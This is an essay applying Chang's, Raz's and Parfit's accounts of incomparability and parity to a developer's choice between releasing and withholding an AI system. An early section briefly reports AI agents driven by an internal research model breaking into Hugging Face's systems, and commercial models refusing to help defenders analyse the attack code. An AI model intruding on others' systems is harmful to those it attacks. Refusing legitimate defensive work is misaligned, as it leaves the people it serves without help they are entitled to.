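# Moral incomparability in decisions to release or withhold AI systems

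## Releasing or withholding an AI system, and what it means to rank the two

Two options are morally incomparable when neither is morally better than the other, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Philosophers disagree about whether any options are morally incomparable, and have argued mostly over careers, artists and public policies. The same question arises when an AI developer decides who, if anyone, may use a finished system. A wide release may save many people time and effort but seriously harm others, and it is not obvious that there is a correct rate for weighing these benefits against the harms.

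### The options and the people they affect

The word "release" covers many arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access from fully closed to fully open and described a tension between openness, which shares power that a few large companies would otherwise hold, and closedness, which limits harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the same range into seven levels. Five options are enough for the moral question: internal use only, access for selected defenders, hosted access, open weights, and withdrawal after release.

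When a company keeps a system for internal use only, nobody outside the company runs it. The developer gains most, because it can use the system for its own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies have strong incentives to keep their most capable systems for uses that are too strategically important or too risky to expose to customers. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment.

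A developer can also give the system first to people who protect others, such as security teams that look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic did this with its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). This gives a head start to the chosen defenders and the people who depend on the software they repair. Defenders outside the group gain nothing yet. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how the value of the head start depends on the speed of defenders and attackers. If a defender needs two years on average to put protection in place, and capable attackers need three months on average to obtain an equivalent model elsewhere, a one-year head start has about an 11% chance of producing protection in time. Extending the head start could not raise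 that chance above one in nine.

With hosted access, people use the model through the developer's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the case for this approach, which is that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access through a controlled interface. Hosted access benefits far more people than a defenders' programme does, though Commey points out that prices and eligibility rules shut some users out and that the provider may see what the others type. Third parties, who face a system's risks without using it or having agreed to those risks, remain exposed to users who get round the safeguards. A developer that chooses a middle position also does not always stay there. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access in 2022, and according to Solaiman the model's weights leaked 12 days later.

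A model's weights are the numerical parameters it computes with. When a developer releases them openly, anyone can download them, adapt the model to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts these benefits with two drawbacks: malicious users can also adapt the model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

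A developer's ability to withdraw a model depends on how it released it. A company that hosts a model can switch it off, though this disrupts everyone who relies on it. After an open-weight release, platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which makes casual misuse harder, but determined people can still find copies elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a repaired version.

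### Why withholding is not neutral

Withholding a model carries its own risks, because the company usually goes on using it and outsiders have little chance to examine the risks they face as a result. Delaney and colleagues describe two sources of danger. The model may act harmfully on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor may misuse it or steal its weights. Models that stay inside a company often don't get the outside testing and public scrutiny that come with a product launch, and staff may work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds a political danger, that a developer could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing.

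In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, an event that bears on both sides of the matter. OpenAI's investigation, which Commey reviews, identified the main driver as a research model reserved for internal use. So a model that no customer had used harmed an outside company. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial hosted models refused to handle the malicious code, so the staff finished the work with a model they ran themselves. Commey cautions that none of this shows that public release would have prevented the intrusion.

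Withholding a system also delays the people who would use it, and it may delay defenders more than attackers. In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute for the withheld system at a constant yearly rate λ, so the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt). Immediate release therefore adds q·e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that date, where q is how useful the system is to the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the system is equally useful to both (q = 1), release adds about 0.39 to the attackers' capability at the one-year mark and about 0.50 to the defenders'. If the rates are instead 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, attackers gain more, at about 0.82 against 0.22. In either case, opportunistic attackers gain nearly the whole of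 q from a public release because they have hardly any other way to get such a system. These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. The delay may in any case be short. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight systems performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

### A hypothetical case

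Real decisions mix all of these effects, so when the options cannot be ranked, it is hard to tell whether the facts are unclear or the values cannot be compared. To remove uncertainty about the facts, suppose a developer has three options and knows the consequences of each for certain.

| Option | Hours saved for users per year | Third parties who each suffer a serious loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release (R) | 50 million | 200 |
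| Withholding (W) | none | none |
| Improved release (R+) | 51 million | 200 |

The figures are invented to show the structure of the choice, and they don't estimate anything about an actual system. The case leaves out the risks of internal use and the harm that delay does to defenders, so W has fewer drawbacks than withholding does in practice. R+ results in the same 200 losses as R and saves users 2% more time. This makes it a small improvement on R, meaning a change that makes an option definitely better, but only slightly.

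### Better, worse and equally good

The question of whether R is better than W is incomplete until we say in what respect. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, compares such questions to asking whether one stick is greater than another without saying whether we mean length or mass. Comparison is a three-place relation between X, Y and what Chang calls the covering consideration, V. With respect to V, X is worse than Y when Y is better than X, and the two are equally good when they share exactly the same place in the ranking, so that swapping one for the other makes no difference in that respect.

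Chang does not write about AI, but her terms extend easily to the release case. With respect to time saved, R+ is better than R, and R is better than W. With respect to sparing third parties serious loss, W is better than both releases, and R and R+ are equally good. The hard comparison is between R and W with respect to overall moral value, which includes both the time users save and the losses to third parties.

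The covering consideration also determines what counts as a justification. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject imagines a judge who must award a piano prize for musical talent. The judge cannot justify the award by saying that the winner looked attractive or played the judge's favourite Chopin, because the prize is for neither. Similarly, a developer that fails to rank R and W morally, and then picks the one with the lower legal liability, still lacks a moral justification for its choice, even if it has a sound one with respect to liability.

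Some covering considerations do not apply to some pairs. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than a dream, because neither has a taste. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and distinguishes them from incomparable pairs, where the covering consideration applies but the comparison still fails. Overall moral value applies to both R and W, since each clearly has moral features to assess, so they are not noncomparable in that respect.

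### No common unit, trumping, unranked and incomparable

People often say that one cannot put a price on a serious loss, or that hours and injuries are apples and oranges. These remarks can mean several things, some of which are compatible with a clear ranking.

The mildest reading is that there is no common unit. Things can be ranked without one, as in a list of priorities, which shows what comes first but not by how much. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, reserves the word "incommensurable" for items that no shared unit can measure, and shows that such items may still have an order. For example, giving an annual bonus to Oxfam may be morally better than spending it on a new car, even though there may be no unit that expresses the value of both. Incomparable items, however, must lack a common unit, because a common unit would provide a comparison. For AI release,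 this means that the lack of an exchange rate between hours saved and losses suffered does not by itself prevent a ranking. A release that saved each user one second a year and caused 200 strangers a serious loss each would be worse than withholding on almost any moral view.

One value trumps another when any amount of the first, however small, outranks any amount of the second, however large. In Chang's example, if the use of one's limbs trumps eating chocolate, no amount of chocolate could match the use of even a little finger. A weaker version, which philosophers call discontinuity, holds only above some threshold. A great deal of chocolate might then outrank the use of a little finger, but no amount would outrank the use of a large toe or anything more important. Trumping differs from incomparability because it ranks the options. If sparing third parties a serious loss trumped saving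 users time, W would be better than R, R+, and even a release that saved a trillion hours. Chang suspects that some alleged cases of incomparability are really cases of trumping. People who call friendship and money incomparable tend to mean that they would never give up a friend for money, which ranks friendship above money. If the two were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, because incomparability holds equally in both directions.

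Two options are unranked when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. For example, a student who knows both law and philosophy well may judge that neither would be the better course for her, but that they would not be equally good either. If she is right, the two are unranked with respect to what matters in her choice. Calling them unranked does not explain why the ranking fails.

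Calling options incomparable is a stronger claim, that no positive relation holds between them. "Better than" is a positive relation because it describes how two things stand to each other, whereas "not better than" describes only how they do not. In one of Chang's examples, two paintings may be incomparable with respect to beauty although one clearly has the higher market value. If better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations, every unranked pair is also incomparable. Chang denies that they are the only ones and proposes a fourth, being "on a par", which would make some unranked options comparable. In her *Introduction* she doubts that any options for choice are incomparable.

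Philosophers use the terms for these ideas differently. Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. James Griffin counted trumping and discontinuity as forms of incommensurability, even though a value that trumps another may be measurable on the same scale. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies "incommensurable" to any pair in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good, which is what "unranked" means here. Chang uses it to mean only that the items share no unit of measurement. Most people would readily agree that hours of saved time and serious losses to strangers are incommensurable in Chang's sense. The claim that R and W are unranked is much stronger and needs its own argument.

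## The small-improvement argument

If two options are equally good, slightly improving one should make it better than the other. But sometimes it doesn't seem to, as when a person who can't rank two careers still can't rank them after one gains a slightly higher salary. Many philosophers conclude that such options were never equally good, and that if neither was better, they are unranked. Ruth Chang called this the small-improvement argument and sets it out in numbered steps in *Hard Choices* (2017).

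### The premises and the derivation

Let A and B be two options, A+ a slightly improved version of A, and V the covering consideration. Chang starts from three premises, all of them about how the options compare with respect to V:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

She also relies on a principle she calls the Substitutability of Equality. If two items are equally good with respect to V, we can always substitute one for the other in comparisons with respect to V.

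If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A, so it would be better than B, which contradicts premise 3. A and B are therefore not equally good. By premise 1, neither is better than the other, so none of the three relations holds between them and they are unranked.

Chang believes the argument does not establish incomparability, because two items can be comparable in a fourth way, besides one being better than, worse than or equal to the other. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she calls the opposing view the Trichotomy Thesis.

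Her main example in *Hard Choices* is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both and judge that neither tastes better. Then you add a dollop of whipped cream to the pie, which makes it tastier. You try both again and still judge that neither tastes better. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty to you, the pie with cream would have tasted better than the sorbet. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty.

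Chang chose a matter of taste because people have special authority over their own tastes. How the pie tastes to you now depends on your judgement, within a margin of error, so it is hard to argue that you have overlooked some fact that would rank the desserts. She extends the point to a weightier choice, between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. You have the same authority over which is more painful, and you could reasonably judge that neither is and that they are not equally painful.

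### Applying the premises to release

Chang does not apply the argument to AI, but the hypothetical developer's options fit its structure. A is the release (R), with 50 million hours saved and 200 serious losses. A+ is the improved release (R+), B is withholding (W), and V is overall moral value.

The judgement that R is neither better nor worse than W is the hardest of the three to defend. Someone who thinks that sparing strangers a serious loss always matters more than saving users time will reject it, because on that view W is better. Almost anyone with an exact exchange rate between hours and losses will reject it too. R saves 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work, for each loss it causes. If a serious loss counts for less than that, R is better, and if it counts for more, W is better. If it counts for exactly 250,000 hours, the two are equally good, but then R+ is better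 than W and premise 3 is false, so no exact rate makes all the premises true.

Only someone who has thought about the matter and found no exact rate for weighing saved hours against a serious loss can use the premise. She may be sure that a serious loss outweighs one saved hour and that a trillion saved hours outweigh a serious loss, yet find no reason to set the rate at 200,000 hours rather than 300,000. Critics reply that she may not know the right rate, or that "better" may be too vague to settle the case.

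A developer also lacks the diner's authority, because it can be wrong about whether releasing is morally better than withholding, however carefully it has considered the question. Chang's answer is that people in such cases don't need knowledge to decide, only practical certainty, which means enough confidence given what is at stake. Being fairly sure is enough when the question is whether you turned off the kitchen lights, but not when it is whether you left your baby in a hot car. Chang accepts that practical certainty gets harder to reach as the stakes rise, but she argues that people can reach it in some hard cases and that we might then extrapolate to others. With 200 serious losses at stake, a developer needs far more confidence than a diner does. The dessert case shows that unranked options are possible, but it is only weak evidence that R and W are among them.

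The judgement that R+ is better than R is much safer. It follows from Strong Pareto, the principle that one thing is better overall than another if it is better along one dimension of value and at least as good along all the others. Hedden and Muñoz defend this principle against recent counterexamples in *Dimensions of Value*. R+ saves more time than R and leads to the same losses. A careful person would also check that the same people suffer those losses and that the extra hours are not distributed unfairly among users.

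The improvement must count with respect to V, and Chang warns against "mere sweetenings", such as adding a dollar or a beach holiday to an option when money and holidays had no part in the original comparison. Suppose R+ saved no extra hours but earned the developer another $10 million. The developer might well prefer R+ to R, but it would not follow that R+ was morally better, and the argument would switch from one covering consideration to another. Saving users more hours avoids this problem because hours saved already count in favour of R.

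The judgement that R+ is not better than W has to come from comparing the two afresh, as the diner tastes the pie again. It cannot be inferred from the size of the improvement alone, because if R and W were equally good, a gain of 2% would be enough to make R+ better than W, and anyone who assumes that they are not equally good has assumed what the argument is meant to prove. A board might, for example, spend weeks failing to rank R and W, and then learn from an analyst that the release would save 51 million hours, not 50 million. If the two options had been equally good, this correction should settle the matter in favour of release. If the board members find the choice just as difficult as before, and realise that the difficulty never depended on the last million hours, they have a reason to accept the premise.

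### Where the argument came from

The small-improvement argument grew out of a test that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1954. To tell whether someone is indifferent between two options or slightly prefers one, he proposed adding a small bonus to one option and seeing whether the person then chooses it. Savage did not use the test to argue that options can be unranked. According to *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of that argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The first version Chang knows of is the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's, from 1974.

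In de Sousa's example, a woman seems indifferent between keeping her virtue and accepting $1,000 to give it up. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so by the usual axioms of preference she should accept $1,500. She refuses it, and de Sousa concluded that virtue and the money were incomparable for her.

Later versions compared the value of the options themselves. In 1986 Joseph Raz described a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slight improvement to the legal career doesn't seem to make it better than the musical one. In Derek Parfit's 1984 example, two poets and a novelist are candidates for a literary prize. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First Poet, and neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. Parfit thought that the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist. Raz took his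 example to show incomparability, while Parfit held that the First Poet and the Novelist were roughly equal.

### Do people make these judgements?

Philosophers had mostly relied on their own reactions to such examples. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, surveyed members of the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In their first study, 99 people imagined choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist. They could answer that the legal career was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. They then compared the legal career plus two extra days of holiday with the career as an artist, and finally the legal career with and without the extra days. Another 97 people answered similar questions about jobs at two law firms, which Messerli and Reuter expected them to find equally good.

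Of the 42 people who at first ranked neither the lawyer's career nor the artist's higher, 33 still ranked neither higher after the lawyer gained two days of holiday. Of those who at first ranked neither law firm higher, about 85% switched to the firm that offered the extra days. This is what one would expect if the second group thought the firms equally good but most of the first group did not think the careers equally good. A second study, which used a one-dollar bonus and compared going out with friends to doing sports, had a similar outcome.

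Of the 33 who stuck with "neither", 20 said that the legal career was better with the extra holiday than without it, so only 20 of the original 99 people made all the judgements that the argument requires. Messerli and Reuter suggest that some of the other 13 were trying to be consistent, weren't paying attention, or found two days too little to care about.

In *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice* (2017), Reuter and Messerli asked 151 people to name two drinks, events or courses of study that they could not rank, and then offered them a bonus, a 5% discount on one of the two. The table shows how many people in both papers still ranked neither option above the other after the bonus, and how many of them thought the bonus was an improvement.

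| Choice | Year | Still "neither" after the bonus | Of these, thought the bonus an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | 2016 | 33 | 20 |
| Friends or sports | 2016 | 24 | 17 |
| Two courses of study | 2017 | 29 | 17 |
| Two events | 2017 | 14 | 3 |
| Two drinks | 2017 | 21 | 6 |

The researchers concluded from the 2017 results that people tend to make the full set of judgements only when a choice is important, as a decision about releasing an AI system would be. The low numbers for drinks and events may partly reflect the order of the questions. When the researchers asked a separate group of 103 people only whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price, between 85% and 91% said it was.

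These results give the argument modest support. Some non-philosophers share the philosophers' judgements, but most people in the career study did not make all of them, and 57 of the 99 ranked one career above the other at the outset. The multiple-choice format also makes the answers hard to interpret. Participants could not answer "equally good" or "I can't tell", so "neither better nor worse" could mean either. The questions were also about people's preferences for their own lives, not about harm to strangers.

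Messerli and Reuter also describe the people who made all the judgements as reasoning intransitively, which sounds like calling them irrational. They mean that these people violate the principle that if A+ is better than A, and B is not better than A, then A+ is better than B. This principle holds if every pair of options is ranked and equally good options can replace each other, but someone who thinks A and B are unranked has no reason to accept it. She can still accept that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

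In a further study, Messerli and Reuter tested whether people treat unranked options as incomparable. Their 71 participants ranked neither a legal career nor an architect's career above the other. The researchers asked them how many extra days of holiday would persuade them to choose one of the two, and the average answer was about nine. They reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, people would choose based on the holiday alone, so those who cared most about holidays would ask for the fewest days. They found no significant correlation between how much people cared about holidays and how many days they asked for, and concluded that people were comparing the careers roughly. This evidence is weak, because the lack of a significant correlation among 71 people could have several causes, including differences in how they used the scale for rating the importance of holidays.

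### Giving up transitivity instead

The small-improvement argument is usually used against completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh (2023) objects that it can equally be used against transitivity. The relevant form of transitivity is that if x is better than y, and y and z are equally good, then x is better than z. Chang does not list this as a premise, but Raleigh shows that it follows from her principle of substitution.

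The argument can be reversed by keeping Chang's three premises and assuming completeness. Neither R nor W is better than the other, so they must be equally good. R+ is better than R, and R is as good as W, but R+ is not better than W, so transitivity fails. If Chang's premises are true, completeness and transitivity cannot both be true, but the premises alone give no reason to reject one rather than the other. Raleigh concludes that the original argument can persuade only someone who already has a reason to prefer transitivity over completeness.

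Raleigh doubts the natural reply that transitivity is obviously correct. The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay a little for each trade and end up where she started, only poorer. Some philosophers answer that she could foresee this and refuse to trade. Raleigh adds that money-pump arguments for transitivity depend on completeness, so they are little help to someone who must choose between the two principles.

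Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to transitivity. Larry Temkin has argued that an option's value may depend on what we compare it with. On this view, a million extra hours could decide the comparison between R+ and R, where nothing else differs, but have no weight in the comparison between R+ and W, where 200 people's losses are at stake. Critics have also challenged completeness, which Robert Aumann described in 1962 as perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, but he stresses that the small-improvement argument does not support this leaning.

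Raleigh is right about the logic, but how much this matters depends on what "equally good" means. He writes mainly about preferences, and it is easy to imagine someone who is indifferent between options without treating them as interchangeable. But if two options are equally good only when they have exactly the same place in a ranking, then anything better than one must be better than the other. Someone who gives up transitivity must therefore use "equally good" for a looser relation, which can hold between R and W and between R+ and W even though R+ is better than R. A defender of unranked options could accept all of this and disagree only about what to call that relation. Both sides would tell the developer that R+ is better than R, that neither release is better than withholding, and that a million more hours will not change this.

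One can also keep both principles and reject the premises. Raleigh cites the legal philosopher Donald Regan, who held that a fully rational person would never be justified in making this set of judgements and should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare.

### An improvement too small to notice

Another objection is that the improvement may be too small to notice. If you can't taste the one dollop of cream, you have no grounds for judging that the pie has improved, so your comparison with the sorbet naturally stays the same. Chang replies that we can make the improvement bigger, adding a second dollop and a pinch of cinnamon until the pie definitely tastes better, and then compare it with the sorbet again.

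The objection is weaker against the release case, because the judgement that R+ is better than R rests on known figures rather than on someone's sense of taste. A million hours is about 500 years of full-time work. A critic could still say that R+ is better than W by a margin too small for anyone to detect.

Chang's remedy helps here too. Imagine eleven releases that all cause the same 200 losses and save 50 million hours, 51 million, and so on up to 60 million. Each is better than the one before, so at most one of them can be equally as good as withholding. If all eleven are neither better nor worse than withholding, at least ten are unranked with it. Someone who judges all eleven this way can't attribute her judgment to the smallness of a single step, because the last release saves 20% more hours than the first. She may still not know where release becomes better than withholding, and larger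 steps don't rule that out.

Making the improvement bigger by adding more hours also makes it more likely that the improved release is better than withholding, which would make premise 3 false. The argument works only if some improvement is large enough to make release definitely better than it was, but too small to make it better than withholding.

### Huge improvements

In a colloquium talk at Stockholm University, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argued that two options may be comparable even if a huge improvement to one would not make it better than the other. Such a case might suggest that the options are incomparable and not just close together. In her view, however, they can still be comparable in a coarse way, for instance because both are good, both are bad, or both are fairly neutral. Two wonderful careers would both still be good even if a large improvement to either one did not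 make it better than the other.

If each of two options can be classed on its own as good, bad or fairly neutral, the two are at least coarsely comparable. Andreou infers that if any options are incomparable, at least one of them must fit none of these classes. The most likely candidates combine a positive feature with a negative one. A second huge-improvement argument supports the idea that some options fit none of the classes. A huge improvement should make a fairly neutral option clearly good, so if an option did not seem bad before the improvement and still does not seem good after it, none of the three labels fits.

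Andreou does not discuss AI, but her test applies to options like R. Withholding in the hypothetical case saves no time and causes no losses, so it is a natural zero point. If R is neither better nor worse than W, then R is neither good nor bad overall. Calling a release that seriously harms 200 people "fairly neutral" may seem odd, as though little were at stake.

To apply the test, suppose that the release saved 500 million hours a year, ten times as many as R, and still caused 200 losses. Some people will say that it is now clearly good. For them, R was fairly neutral, meaning that its benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. Others will say that no amount of saved time could justify the losses. They think R is bad and W is better, so they reject the small-improvement argument's first premise. R resists classification only for someone who takes neither view and finds that even the enlarged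 release is neither good, bad nor fairly neutral.

That position is possible, but a better example than R would be a release that gave millions of poor people reliable legal advice and also helped someone kill 200 strangers. The benefit in R is saved time, which is a modest good, and most people can imagine either having enough of it or never having enough.

An option that resists classification may still be comparable with others. R+ would be as hard to classify as R, but better than R. Andreou accepts that resisting classification need not make options incomparable, so a sceptic can still deny that any options are incomparable. She adds that this denial then matters less, because options need very little in common to count as comparable.

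## Incomparable, on a par or roughly equal

If the small-improvement argument succeeds for the hypothetical developer, R and W are unranked, but philosophers disagree about how two such options are related. Joseph Raz would call them incomparable, Derek Parfit imprecisely equal, and Ruth Chang on a par. None of the three wrote about releasing AI systems, so what follows about R and W extends their views to a new case.

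### What each view implies for R and W

Raz treated the judgements in the small-improvement argument as a test for incomparability, and by that test R and W are incomparable. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, say this test set the direction of later research, although many philosophers who use it deny that it detects incomparability. On Raz's view, the developer can describe what R and W would each do and say that neither is better, but there is nothing positive to say about how they compare in overall moral value.

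Raz also thought that some things are incomparable because people refuse to trade them. Part of being married, for instance, is not treating time with one's spouse as something to exchange for money. This gives little reason to think that R and W are incomparable. The developer has no such relationship with the strangers whom R would harm, and if it refused on principle to accept their losses in exchange for users' time, it would be ranking W above R.

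Parfit held that some comparisons are imprecise. In his example of the literary prize, the First Poet and the Novelist are comparable, but not so exactly that a poet slightly better than the First Poet must beat the Novelist. *Incommensurable Values* quotes his later statement that such imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", so he did not attribute it to ignorance. He also denied that it came from vague concepts. On this view, a fully informed developer would still find R only imprecisely as good as W. Parfit's earlier term, "roughly equal", can wrongly suggest that R and W are nearly the same or that the choice between them hardly matters.

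Chang reads Parfit as keeping the three familiar relations and giving each a precise and a rough version, which makes six. Her own proposal adds a fourth relation, being on a par, which she explains through differences in value. If one option is better, the difference favours it and its size is more than zero. If the options are equally good, the difference favours neither and its size is zero. If they are on a par, the difference favours neither but its size is more than zero. Incomparable options have no difference in value, not even a difference of zero.

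In *Hard Choices*, Chang tries to make sense of a difference that has a size but no direction by pointing out that values have qualities as well as quantities. A thimbleful of lemon sorbet gives less pleasure overall than a generous slice of apple pie, even though the two pleasures are of different kinds. A proper bowl of sorbet and an ordinary slice of pie give similar amounts of pleasure, but the pleasures still differ in kind, so the two are not equal. If R and W are on a par, the moral difference between them may be large without favouring either.

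Chang had earlier compared parity to distance. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, and that distance favours neither city. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance is not something one city has more of than the other. To compare the cities themselves, we would have to compare something like how far north they are, and that difference has a direction. Carlson adds that if options on a par differ only in the quality of their value, not its quantity, it is hard to see how parity differs from incomparability. His objection shows that the analogy cannot explain parity, though it does not prove that parity is impossible.

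One could object that the dispute is only about a word, because if "incomparable" just means that neither option is better and they are not equally good, no two options could be unranked and comparable. Chang answers by imagining someone who recognises only "better" and "worse" and calls every other pair incomparable. We would tell her she had overlooked that two things can be equally good. People who recognise only three relations may have overlooked a fourth in the same way. To show that they have, Chang needs an example of two options that are unranked but still comparable.

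### The chaining argument

Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She assumes that neither was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative, and then argues as follows:

1. Imagine a sculptor who is slightly worse than Michelangelo in one respect of creativity and exactly like him in every other. Imagine another who is slightly worse again, and continue down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor.
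2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
3. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Chang calls this the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle.
4. The sculptor just above Talentlessi differs from him by one such change, so Mozart is comparable with that sculptor too.
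5. Repeating this step all the way up the series shows that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. Mozart is neither better than, worse than nor equal to Michelangelo, so some fourth relation must hold between them.

A shorter argument would be that Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and Talentlessi with Michelangelo, so Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Chang avoids this argument because it assumes that comparability is transitive, which is controversial. Her principle concerns only the effect of a small change.

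Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. From the 1930s, many economists held that one person's well-being cannot be compared with another's. They could still say that one state of affairs was better than another if it was better for someone and worse for nobody, and they could treat all other unequal states as incomparable. Suppose your well-being is 10 and mine is 9 in one state, while yours is 9 and mine is 10 in another. These states are incomparable under the economists' rule. But if your well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better than the first. Here a small change in one respect makes incomparable states comparable. Chang therefore restricts her principle to cases where we can balance the relevant considerations against each other, as people do when they weigh a high salary against pleasant working conditions.

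The argument also works only if there is a series in which nothing new becomes relevant. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary little by little from $82,000 to $515,600. At some point the lawyer joins the very rich, which may itself matter to the comparison. If it does, the later steps are no longer changes in a single respect. Chang replies that this doesn't happen in every series, and that she needs only one where it doesn't.

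### A chain of releases

We can build a similar series for the developer. Every release in it saves 50 million hours. The first causes no serious losses and is better than W, so the two are comparable. Each later release causes one more loss than the one before, and the release with 200 losses is R. If one more loss cannot make a release incomparable with W, then the release with one loss is comparable with W, so is the release with two, and so on up to R. Since we have assumed that R and W are unranked, they must then be on a par.

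One might object that a serious loss is not a small change, least of all to the person who suffers it. The series could instead take smaller steps, each raising one person's chance of such a loss by a tenth of a percentage point. This change brings back the uncertainty that the hypothetical case left out, but the argument's structure stays the same.

The first loss is a bigger problem for Chang's argument. Some people think that no benefit to users can be balanced against a serious loss to a stranger, and they might apply the economists' rule. They would say that the release with no losses is better than W, because it helps some people and harms nobody, but that the release with one loss is incomparable with W. For them, Chang's principle fails at the first step, and her own restriction means that it does not apply. Her argument can therefore support parity between R and W only if we can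 balance benefits to some people against losses to others.

### Three objections

Boot (2008) argues in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* that small changes can matter more than Chang allows, even when they introduce no new value. He compares three careers on salary and working environment. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for environment, career B scores 5 and 10, and career C scores 1 and 5. C is worse than B because it is worse in both respects. But if we keep raising C's salary, it eventually pays more than B, and we then have to weigh its higher salary against B's better environment, which we didn't have to do before. People who think A and B are incomparable doubt that this trade-off is possible, so pointing out that B is comparable with C doesn't answer their doubt.

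The series of releases has the same weakness if it starts with no losses. We could try to fix this by starting it where a trade-off already exists. Boot considers this approach for careers and imagines a career that pays a few cents more than B but has a much worse environment. It is clearly worse than B, but only because we can ignore a few cents, so again we have not weighed salary against environment. Inferring from such a case that we could also weigh a large difference in salary commits what Boot calls the "insignificant amount fallacy".

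The release case can avoid this fallacy if the series starts with one serious loss, which nobody should treat like a few cents. Someone who judges that 50 million hours outweigh that loss has made a real trade-off between time and harm. Boot would reply that this judgement already assumes that the two can be compared. It does, but only for one loss, and the series still has to extend the comparison to 200 losses. Boot also argues that small steps can lead from a choice that our reasons settle to one that they leave open. Chang can accept this and still deny that the options in the second choice must be incomparable.

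Elson (2014) raises a more damaging objection in *Heaps and Chains*. He compares the chaining argument to a sorites, a fallacy that exploits a vague word. For example, someone with £1 is not rich, and an extra £1 cannot make a person rich, so someone with £1 million is not rich. Chang had noticed the resemblance, but pointed out that some arguments of this form are sound, such as the proof that every number reached by repeatedly adding one to zero is a natural number. She also suggested that "comparable" is not vague, since things can be more or less bald but not more or less comparable. Her main defence was that cases like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good".

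Elson accepts that last claim for the sake of argument and shows that it is not enough. Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable with Mozart, and Talentlessi definitely comparable with Mozart, while it is vague where in the series comparability ends. Chang's principle would then seem true for the same reason that it seems true that £1 can't make anyone rich. If the boundary is instead sharp, the argument is not a sorites. But then accepting the principle just means denying that a sharp boundary exists, and anyone who believes in one has no reason to do that. Elson concludes that the chaining argument should not persuade anyone who did not already reject incomparability, though he does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible.

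His objection applies equally to the releases. Someone can accept that 50 million hours outweigh one serious loss, hold that R is incomparable with W, and admit that she cannot say at which loss the change happens. The series gives her no independent reason to give up any of these claims.

In *Parity and Comparability* (2016), Henrik Andersson raises the related concern that Chang's principle may assume what she needs to prove and would leave little room for incomparability. One can usually worsen an option in small steps until it is clearly worse than the alternative, so if the principle held everywhere, almost every supposed case of incomparability would be a case of parity. Chang leaves some room for incomparability by restricting the principle to cases where the considerations can be balanced, but whether they can be balanced is often the point in dispute.

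These objections leave parity possible but unproven. In *Classifying comparability problems in a way that matters*, Andersson and Herlitz judge that the wider debate over how to explain such cases has reached an impasse and propose sorting the cases by the problems they cause for practical reasoning.

### When either preference is permissible

*Modeling parity and incomparability*, by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2007), explains parity without relying on the chaining argument. It develops Joshua Gert's suggestion that comparing the value of two things means judging which preferences between them are appropriate. One option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it. Two options are equally good if we are rationally required to be indifferent, and on a par if we are rationally permitted to prefer either one.

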